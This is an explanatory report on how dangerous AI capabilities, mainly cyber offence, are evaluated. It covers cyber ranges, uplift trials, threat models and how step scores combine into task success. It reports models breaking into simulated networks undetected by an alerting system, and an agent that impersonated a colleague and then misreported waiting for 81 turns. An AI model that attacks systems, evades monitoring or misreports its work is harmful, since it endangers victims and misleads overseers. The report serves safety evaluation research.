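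An average also treats all steps as equal. If the early steps take an expert a few minutes each and a later one takes half a day, a system that completes 16 of 32 has done far less than half the work. Partial credit can also fail to show what a system could do beyond the point where it got stuck. In the same tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range about attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. AISI could therefore conclude little about its ability to attack the equipment. Separate tasks for the network and the equipment would have tested both abilities.

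Counting only finished runs avoids having to decide how much each step should count, and it matches what matters most to a victim. But a system that stops one step from the end scores the same as one that never starts. The count is also imprecise when there are few runs. With 3 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. Even ten failures out of ten are weak evidence of inability. A system that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten runs about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), and a real attacker may be able to keep trying.

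To account for retries, Liu and colleagues report both the average success rate over three attempts and the share of targets that a system reached in at least one attempt. GPT-5.5 scored 32% and 44%, respectively, on the network tasks. The second measure is more useful when an attacker can retry. Evaluators also need the transcripts to learn why a run stopped, which neither measure shows. Ghanem said that AISI could use automatic graders to find where systems commonly get stuck across hundreds or thousands of runs.

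### One network or many

Critics can fairly object that a range tests only one scenario. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that a model that fails a simulation may still be dangerous in a slightly different one. Success is also hard to generalise from. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The results from AgentCyberRange strengthen the objection. The best systems took over nearly all of some networks but got no further than the entry point in others, so an evaluator with only one of those networks could have judged them either capable or weak.

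Supporters of ranges reply that evaluators should build more of them and make them less alike. AISI had only two in May 2026, but has since built a series of harder ones in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Defences should vary too, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations need active defenders as well as passive, vulnerable targets.

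Evaluators can also build test ranges without planting a way in. AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy, its hardest range, has stronger security and no deliberate route. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

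Removing the planted route makes a success more convincing, because nobody arranged for the attack to be possible. But it also makes a failure harder to interpret, because the network may simply be secure, whereas a system that fails on a network with a known weakness has missed something that was there. Evaluators who want to show that a model is not dangerous therefore have a reason to keep some ranges with planted routes.

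AISI has also let several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own computing platform, which was not built to test AI. The copy had the same defences as the real platform. Every model found problems worth fixing, and one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of their activity as a security event.

If a system succeeds on several networks with different layouts and defences, its results are unlikely to depend on the quirks of one design. But even a larger collection of ranges would not be a random sample of company networks, so the share of ranges that a system beats is not the share of companies it could break into.

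## The case for staged testing tied to a threat model

Suppose a system breaks into eight of ten simulated company networks. To estimate how much harm it could do, an evaluator would also need to know who could access it, how often they would attack, how well their victims defend themselves and what each break-in would cost. The evaluator would need the same information to interpret a score on a set of puzzles. Some researchers therefore argue that neither kind of result measures risk unless it is combined with a threat model that includes people, resources and targets.

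Jackson, Raman and colleagues take this view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They treat a capability as a source of risk, and whether it leads to harm depends on how attackers use it and how well their targets withstand the attack. Tests of isolated capabilities leave out these interactions, so they can overstate or understate the risk. Workshop participants welcomed the UK institute's cyber ranges as closer to real conditions, but also wanted evaluators to design benchmarks around particular scenarios instead of using general ones for everything.

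### Actors at different distances from harm

CSIS explains the idea with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, equipment or access to a target. Every actor already has some of these resources, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A state with centrifuges and trained staff might need only help with design calculations to get closer to a nuclear weapon, while a novice with the same help would still have no centrifuges.

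An August 2026 experiment shows why it matters who uses an AI tool. Researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 and found that 16 worked. CSIS points out that the work required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. Similar tools might therefore help a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider much more than they would help a novice.

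CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. Evaluators would record which obstacle the model weakens, which physical constraints remain, and whether the same capability also helps defenders. They can recruit novices and experts for such a test, but would have to rely on stand-ins or estimates for the most capable actors, such as hostile states.

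The picture also leaves out how many actors are at each distance. A model that helps thousands of petty criminals overcome a small obstacle could do more damage than one that helps a single group overcome a large one.

### Harmful capability uplift

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose measuring the distance directly. They define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model, beyond what conventional tools already allow. Their main measure is a ratio:

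U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If 10% of participants complete a task with ordinary resources and 30% complete it when they also have AI, U is 3. The group without AI must have search engines and other common tools, because otherwise U would include the benefit of help that anyone can already get.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the AI attempts the task alone. Without it, evaluators can't tell whether people and the model achieved something together or people just passed on the model's answer. Evaluators can check by dividing the joint result by the better of the two separate results. If people alone succeed 10% of the time, the model alone 25% and the two together 30%, the joint result is 3 times that of people alone but only 1.2 times that of the model alone, so most of the uplift could have come from the model without much human skill. A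 laboratory task can include this condition only if the AI system can operate the equipment.

The tasks have to be safe substitutes for harmful ones, and success on a substitute may not predict success on the harmful task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by their features, measuring how similar they are, and checking whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about a dangerous one. This makes it easier to inspect the assumption that substitutes are predictive, but the step from safe tasks to the dangerous one remains untested.

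Because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. A trial that finds no significant difference shouldn't count as evidence of safety on its own. Researchers should test whether the uplift is below a limit they set in advance.

Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of such an uplift, but this threshold doesn't suit every task. If 25% of people succeed without AI, U can't exceed 4 even if everyone succeeds with it. The ratio also becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, which they treat as a sign that the model has created a new capability. But if none of 20 people in a control group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. An infinite ratio may therefore reflect only the small size of the trial, so evaluators should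 report both success rates alongside it.

A measure that compares results with and without AI may also become harder to use. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable records of attacks carried out without advanced AI to become scarce as attackers adopt it and their use goes unreported. Researchers might then have to establish the baseline by recruiting people and withholding AI from them.

Large trials can take months, and developers release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to fit a regression, a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Evaluators would run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passes a limit. Fitting the regression requires many comparable trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the existing ones for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. For now, the proposal is more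 useful for deciding when to run a large trial than for replacing one.

### The staged sequence

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar way to save effort across its three kinds of assessment. A developer first compares a new model with models it has already assessed. If the comparison can't show that the risk is low enough, evaluators test whether the new model removes the bottlenecks in the threat model. If they can't identify any bottleneck that the new model leaves in place, they simulate the threat.

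For example, a company might stop at the comparison for a small model that is weaker than one it already considers safe. Its next model does better, so evaluators test whether novices using it can solve laboratory problems. The company might stop there if the novices still do much worse than people with doctorates in the field, since the bottleneck probably remains. If they come close, the company would move on to a simulation. By using experts as the standard, the company assumes that people well below that level don't pose an unacceptable risk, which is a claim about the threat and needs its own evidence.

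Developers can exempt models trained with relatively little computing power from even the first comparison, although a small model trained mainly on biological sequences may still need a closer look. They also have reason to depart from the order when a model has a new ability, such as interpreting laboratory images, because it may deserve thorough testing even if its general scores are unremarkable. The Forum accepts that the stages can overlap or repeat, and that a trial with human participants may be useful at any point to check whether experts have identified the right bottlenecks.

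The Forum also suggests that simulations are sometimes better used to assess the general state of AI periodically than to test each new release. Developers could then apply the result to models similar to the one tested. This would save a lot of work, but the conclusion would depend on how similar the models are.

### From scores to steps in an attack

Staging determines which test to run next, but not what a score means for an attacker. Researchers have built risk models to work that out.

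In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main cyber risk is that AI could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, along with records of past incidents, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and denial of service (overloading a website or network until it stops working). To find the stages that have been hardest for attackers, they used detailed accounts of breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical cases.

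Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private CTF challenges from Pattern Labs that covered these bottlenecks, including some set in simulated networks. The model solved 11, or 22%. It was far weaker than today's best models, so its failures matter less now than the way the team organised the results. The model solved 40% of the challenges related to avoiding detection and attribution, but only about 6% of those related to exploiting software flaws. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, which could help defenders decide what to work on first.

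Rodriguez and colleagues planned to measure how much AI reduces the cost of an attack by looking at the time it takes compared with a human, the expertise its user needs and its ability to repeat the attack on many targets. But they mainly report success rates, from which they infer where costs might fall. A 40% success rate doesn't show how much time or money an attacker saves. Estimating those savings relies on expert judgement, as do the choice of bottlenecks and the tasks' difficulty ratings.

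Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to put numbers on the connection. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each estimates the expected harm in a year by multiplying four quantities:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

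In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI doubled the success rate and drew in another 50 groups, the harm would triple to $60 million. A benchmark is most directly relevant to the success rate, but it can't measure how many more people would take up crime.

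To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They include a step only if failing at it would defeat the attack. They then link steps to two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which experts were asked how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.

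Nine cyber security experts answered questions like this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value was between those two. They did this for five levels of AI capability, then discussed their reasoning and estimated again. The work is demanding, which helps explain why only nine of the 43 experts approached took part. Murray and colleagues sampled from the answers many times to produce a range of possible harms.

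The experts' estimates were least certain for the quantities furthest from anything a benchmark measures. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of completing a step, and their disagreement about those quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of this may be because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

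For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts and had one human expert review its estimates. In the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the human experts expected far larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. Estimated harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts expecting AI tools to hinder attackers and partly to the unrealistically narrow ranges they gave. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

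The largest estimated relative increase at that level of AI was in the amateur phishing scenario, which had one of the weakest links between benchmark scores and the steps of the attack. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts had to infer it from performance on software puzzles. Testing persuasive emails on volunteers would have given better evidence, even if it covered only one part of the attack.

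Cybench has also become so easy that it no longer distinguishes the strongest models. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues rejected it for this reason and chose complete runs of AISI's cyber range The Last Ones as their main indicator of cyber capability. They cite a later AISI result in which Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten runs, compared with three in the April report.

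Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula for expected harm and add a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for tightly controlled access, and can be higher for open weights. They estimate that, for a model like Mythos Preview, access controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its public level to keep the additional harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion a year of additional harm under public access.

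That figure depends on a rough estimate that cyber crime would cause $500 billion in annual losses without AI, with plausible values from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at $100 billion, the result for public access would fall only to about $13 billion, still above $1 billion. But this check doesn't vary the assumptions about AI's effect, for which Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values. The result from The Last Ones is also only a proxy, because that cyber range starts with the attacker already inside the network. When Anterola and colleagues tried the method on biology, they found too little evidence to set a limit.

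They also propose a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Developers would add safeguards once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero, with the token budget, scaffold and number of runs fixed in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the kind of interval they use, however, a single success always meets that requirement. One success in ten runs, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. To prevent this, they would need to set a minimum rate above zero.

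### Which system evaluators test

A risk model can't correct for testing the wrong system. If criminals use a model with web access and a good scaffold, a score from the model alone may understate performance at every step where those additions help. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the model, its prompt and its scaffold as one system.

OpenAI's framework partly does this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its commitment to test with the most capable system settings, very few safety refusals and "the best presently-available scaffolds". The tests should also reflect how much access users will have, so OpenAI would train the model further on dangerous tasks if it planned to release the weights. Like Goemans and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to match their effort to what each kind of attacker could do.

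Frameworks differ in what the result of such a test would trigger. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much expected harm is added compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped cyber attacks as a threshold category in the February 2026 version of its policy but still tests for them.

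The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models and doesn't cover AI systems as such. But it asks these providers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that might incorporate the model, and the computing power available when the model runs. It also asks them to combine test results with other evidence, including past incidents, and to model and estimate the risk.

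The Code's appendix on testing is more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires elicitation to match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Possible measures include changing the scaffold and tools, training the model further and allowing more computation. A developer that expects its model to run as an agent would therefore struggle to justify testing the model on its own.

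European rules can also apply to weaker models because of the systems built around them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that a model below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through scaffolding. More recent Commission guidance says that a model's tool use or autonomy can determine whether it counts as a systemic-risk model. The resulting duties still fall on the model's provider, who may know nothing about a scaffold that someone else builds a year later.

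Open-weight models make this problem worse. Suppose someone downloads two models with complementary strengths and combines them in an agent. Each developer may have tested its own model with a good scaffold, but neither had a reason to test that pair. The Code's safety chapter wouldn't require the person who combined them to test the result unless that person counted as the provider of a systemic-risk model. Developers must keep monitoring their models after release, but they can't observe an agent that runs on someone else's computer.

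Government institutes could test such combinations. AISI already tests open-weight models, but in scaffolds it chooses, and it could try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The European Commission has been able to demand access to models or order a recall since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. In practice, nobody has a clear duty to test a privately assembled system, and one might be used in an attack before anyone has tested it realistically.

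### When an early test gives false reassurance

A staged process cannot be more sensitive than its first stage. Suppose that the initial comparison flags 80% of dangerous models and that a simulation would detect 95% of those that reach it. Together they catch 76%. Even a perfect simulation would raise the total only to 80%, because the dangerous models that the comparison missed would never reach it.

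Errors can also build up gradually. The Forum allows developers to accept a modest improvement without in-depth testing if the reference model was far from a dangerous level. If a developer compares each new model only with the previous one, several modest improvements could produce a model much more capable than the last one tested thoroughly. Some developers guard against this by deciding in advance how much improvement or time will trigger a fuller assessment.

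The Forum's broader answer is to make early tests cautious. Developers can send more models to the next stage than they think necessary, since an unnecessary test does less harm than a missed danger. They can also leave a margin for better scaffolds and prompts, and set an expiry date for results.

These precautions help, but nobody can choose a sensible margin without knowing how often the cheap test is wrong. If evaluators run simulations only on models that the cheap test flags, they will never find out how many dangerous ones it missed. The spot checks that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would provide this information if they included models with reassuring scores. But these checks would be the easiest tests to cut from a budget, because most would probably find nothing.

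Spot checks don't protect against a mistake in the threat model itself. If its designers never considered an attacker who combines several AI models, they may leave that attacker out of the benchmark, the bottleneck test and the simulation. Tying every stage to one threat model makes the results easier to interpret but creates this risk. A second threat model, drawn up independently by a separate group, would be a better safeguard than another test stage based on the first.

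Under the Code, developers run lighter tests throughout a model's life. Worrying results can prompt a full assessment, but good results don't excuse developers from completing one before they put the model on the market. They can reuse earlier work only where it is still appropriate.

Independent testing has a larger exception. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that developers don't need outside evaluators for a model shown to be comparably safe to another. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists similar benchmark performance among the grounds for that judgement. A misleading benchmark could therefore let a developer skip the outside testing most likely to reveal the mistake.

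## How scores for single steps combine

When a component benchmark replaces an end-to-end test, the chance of completing the whole task has to be estimated from scores on its steps. The obvious method is to multiply the scores. Whether that works depends on how the steps affect one another, which is the source of much of the disagreement about component benchmarks.

### The product rule

Suppose that a task has n steps, a system must get all of them right, and a single mistake ends the attempt. If the system succeeds at each step with probability p, and its result on one step has no bearing on the others, then:

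chance of finishing = p^n

In a treasure hunt with 32 clues, each leading to the next, a system that solves 95% of clues finishes 0.95^32, or about 19%, of hunts. One that solves 99% finishes about 72%. The two would look similar on a benchmark of single clues, but the second finishes nearly four times as many hunts.

If the weaker system gets a second try at each clue it fails, and that try is independent of the first, it fails both tries on only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of clues. Its success rate per clue rises to 99.75%, and it finishes about 92% of hunts.

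The clues in a hunt may also share a difficulty, such as the language they are written in. Suppose the system can read that language in 95% of hunts, and reading is the only difficulty. It then solves every clue in 95% of hunts and none in the rest, so it scores 95% on clues drawn from many hunts and also finishes 95% of hunts.

| Assumption | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% per step, independent | 19% |
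| 99% per step, independent | 72% |
| 95% per step, with one independent retry | 92% |
| 95% per step, with one shared skill deciding every step | 95% |

Three of these four systems have the same benchmark score, but their chances of finishing range from 19% to 95%. To say much about a long task, an evaluator also needs to know whether the system can try again after a mistake and whether its failures tend to occur together. Running each benchmark item several times helps, because a system that fails the same 5% of clues every time gains nothing from a retry, while one that fails each clue at random 5% of the time gains a lot.

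Dependence can also make the product too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a two-step agent for which the product of the step scores is 25%, as it would be if each step succeeded half the time. If the second step succeeds only when the first fails, the agent never finishes. The chain rule of probability avoids the problem and is exact however the steps depend on one another:

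chance of finishing = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given success at step 1) × P(step 3, given success at steps 1 and 2) × …

Multiplying the success rates for single steps gives the correct success rate for the whole task if evaluators measure each step in the situation that success at the earlier steps creates. In a component benchmark, evaluators measure each step in a situation they prepared themselves, where the success rate may differ.

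A system can't finish a task more often than it completes the hardest necessary step, counting any retries. This limit holds however the steps depend on one another, and finding it doesn't require multiplying the step scores. But when every step has a score of 95%, the limit is also 95%.

Small measurement errors grow too. If a system succeeds in 95 of 100 trials, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 93% or 97%. Over 32 independent steps, a true rate of 93% gives a 10% chance of finishing, and 97% gives 38%.

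### Two models with different strengths

Suppose a task consists of four translations and four calculations, all independent. Model A gets 99% of translations right but only 50% of calculations, and model B has the opposite strengths. Either model alone gets all eight steps right about 6% of the time (0.99^4 × 0.50^4). A perfect router sends every translation to A and every calculation to B, so the pair gets all eight right about 92% of the time (0.99^8).

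An evaluator could predict both results from the scores for each skill, but not from the overall averages. Each model averages 74.5%, and 0.745^8 is about 9%, which is a little too high for one model alone and far too low for the pair. The averages would also be the same if both models were good at translation and bad at calculation. In that case a router couldn't help, and the pair would finish 6% of the time, like either model alone.

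If developers publish only an average score for each model, nobody can work out which pairs of models would be much stronger than either member. Publishing scores by skill would let outsiders at least calculate an upper estimate for each pair and decide which pairs to test.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 92% figure holds only if the router never makes a mistake. If it sends one step in ten to the wrong model, the success rate per step falls to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 94.1%, and the pair finishes the task about 61% of the time. Recognising what kind of step comes next is a separate skill that neither model's benchmark scores measure.

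The calculation also assumes that each model has the information it needs. If A translates a price list but leaves the currency out of the summary it passes to B, B can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer. Even a single model can fail to use information it already has. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that web agents' success rates could fall from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came at the end of a longer history, even though the agents still had the relevant information.

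Shortening the history does not reliably keep success from falling as tasks get longer. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared nine models on tasks such as keeping track of several account balances. Their success fell faster with the number of steps when Mittal shortened the history than when the models could see all of it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that a scaffold with added memory did not improve performance on long tasks for any of ten open-source models and reduced it for six. Mittal's models were mostly small or old, and better memory systems may help more.

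Errors can also pass from one step to the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to use a simulated company's chat system to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Testing any one of those later turns alone would have revealed little wrong with waiting for an answer.

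Wang and colleagues also had an AI model trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first mistake. The median first mistake occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice a mistake and recover. But it does suggest that the step where a failure becomes visible is often a poor guide to the skill that was missing.

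### Milestones and expert help

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use step results to estimate very small chances of success, which are hard to measure with complete runs. If a model completes a task once in 10,000 attempts on average, 400 complete runs will show no success 96% of the time. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed two ways to address this problem.

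The milestone method divides the task into stages that the agent must pass in order. Evaluators start the agent at each stage, after a human has completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates to estimate how often the agent would complete the whole task. If a task has four stages and the agent passes each 10% of the time, it finishes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average. With 100 runs per stage, evaluators would expect about ten successes at each. The standard error of their estimate would be about 64% of the true value, compared with 500% if they used the same 400 runs on the complete task.

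Expert best-of-N is for tasks in which the agent can't pass a milestone. At each step the model produces several possible actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns to them. An expert picks the first one that would make progress. If that action is in position i, the method assumes the model had a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)) of getting the step right on its own, which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Multiplying the probabilities for all the steps gives the estimate for the whole task.

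Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten harmless tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o could complete at least occasionally, so they could compare the estimates with the real success rates. They ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times. Unlike Phuong and colleagues, they started each milestone from a run in which the agent itself had passed the previous one.

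The milestone method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The real rate was then inside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, which is closer to how success works outside a test, the real rate was above the interval for seven tasks. These are four of the ten tasks, with success judged by the final answer:

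| Task | Real success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculations on a sales file | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Puzzles hidden in a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Changing a program, running it and changing it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Two of the seven misses were small enough to be due to chance. The program task is more worrying because the method was meant to estimate rare successes, and its estimate there was thirty times too low, although that comparison rests on only three successes. Højmark and colleagues attribute the errors to routes that the method ignores. An agent can reach the right final answer without passing the milestones in the expected order, and the product leaves those successes out.

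Expert best-of-N has a simpler fault, which is that it at least halves its estimate at every step, even when almost any action would work. The doubling task had eight milestones, so the method estimated a success rate of (1/2)^8, or 0.4%, but the model completed the task 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues show that no adjustment can fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task lowers its estimate until it matches that of a hard one.

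Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, and an evaluator shouldn't use either to claim that a risk is small, since both tended to underestimate risk. Later research has looked more closely at what conclusions a set of failed milestone tests can support. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) return to one of the original tasks, which had four milestones. Two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each milestone, and Phuong and colleagues had calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

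That limit applies to a single attempt, but a determined user can make many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the risk then depends on what a failure costs, much as it does in a video game with or without save points. If p is the small chance of passing each of k milestones and B is the number of tries, the chance of finishing is approximately:

- B × p^k if every failure sends the player back to the start
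- (B × p)^k / k! if the player keeps all progress

They used the forty failures to calculate how many tries an agent could make with its chance of finishing still below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. A try is one attempt at one milestone. The limit was 185 tries if every failure resets the task, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

Even these figures depend on three assumptions that the tests can't check: the agent does no better from the states it reaches itself than from the prepared ones, there is no other route to the goal, and separate attempts don't share a hidden cause of success. Højmark and colleagues' results give particular reason to doubt the second assumption. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) estimates rare outcomes from repeated attempts at the whole problem, without using milestones.

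### Reliability and task length

Evaluators can divide the same task into five steps or fifty, so the number of steps is partly arbitrary. Some researchers measure length by the time a human would need, as METR and AISI do when they calculate time horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like a radioactive substance:

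chance of success = 0.5^(t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The agent would reach 80% reliability on tasks about a third as long as T, 90% at a seventh and 99% at a seventieth. METR measured a 50% horizon (T) of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

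In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's results:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the time scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The value of k makes a large difference at high reliability, which is the part of the curve needed to predict a long task from very reliable short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, but the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and its 99% horizon is about twenty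 times longer than the Weibull's. Ord concluded that these horizons are deeply uncertain.

The falling failure rate may also be an artifact of averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. An agent would complete 72% of one-hour tasks, 56% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, 72% at one hour would imply 51% at two hours and 26% at four. The failure rate is constant within every task, but the average rate falls with length because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks it has not yet failed are mainly easy ones.

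Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can be compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ from one another. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate and some signs of a rising rate for some leading models. But this interpretation also assumes that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same length, and Zhao's experiments show that it may not be.

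In the first of these experiments, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next calculation. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in only 573 runs. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did about 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop.

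When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short chain. A milestone test similarly starts the agent from a prepared state, so it can overestimate how well the agent would do late in a long run, even while it underestimates the overall chance of success by ignoring other routes. Zhao tested small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading agent.

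Another possible cause is that models copy their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's earlier turns, its later accuracy fell, even for larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, so whether errors spread can depend on the kind of model and how it is run.

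Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Under the product rule, those results correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.8% per step. Both models would look perfect on a benchmark of a hundred single additions, although GPT-5 could handle a task eighteen times as long.

A curve can fit the product rule even if the steps aren't equally reliable. In Mittal's experiments, a constant success rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but within long runs, accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

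Model rankings can also change as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* reports that GLM-4.5 Air ranked first of ten models on short tasks and fourth on very long ones. A developer who relies on short tasks to show that a new model is weaker than an old one could get the order wrong.

### Direct tests of the prediction

A few researchers have measured the parts and the whole in the same setting. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) has agents retrieve and change data in simulated online services, both in single tasks and in chains of up to 20 tasks. The 19 models passed 93% of the single tasks and, excluding chains that no model passed, 74% of the 20-task chains. The pass rate for long chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the rates for their parts.

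The test's design explains at least some of this apparently strong evidence against the product rule. The agent received one overall goal, and many of the 20 tasks did not depend on one another. Successful agents typically made only 14 calls to the services, so they could evidently skip some of the nominal steps, and 20 was the wrong number to use in the calculation. Most failures also had the same cause. In 77% of failed runs, the agent left the data in the correct final state but then got the final answer wrong.

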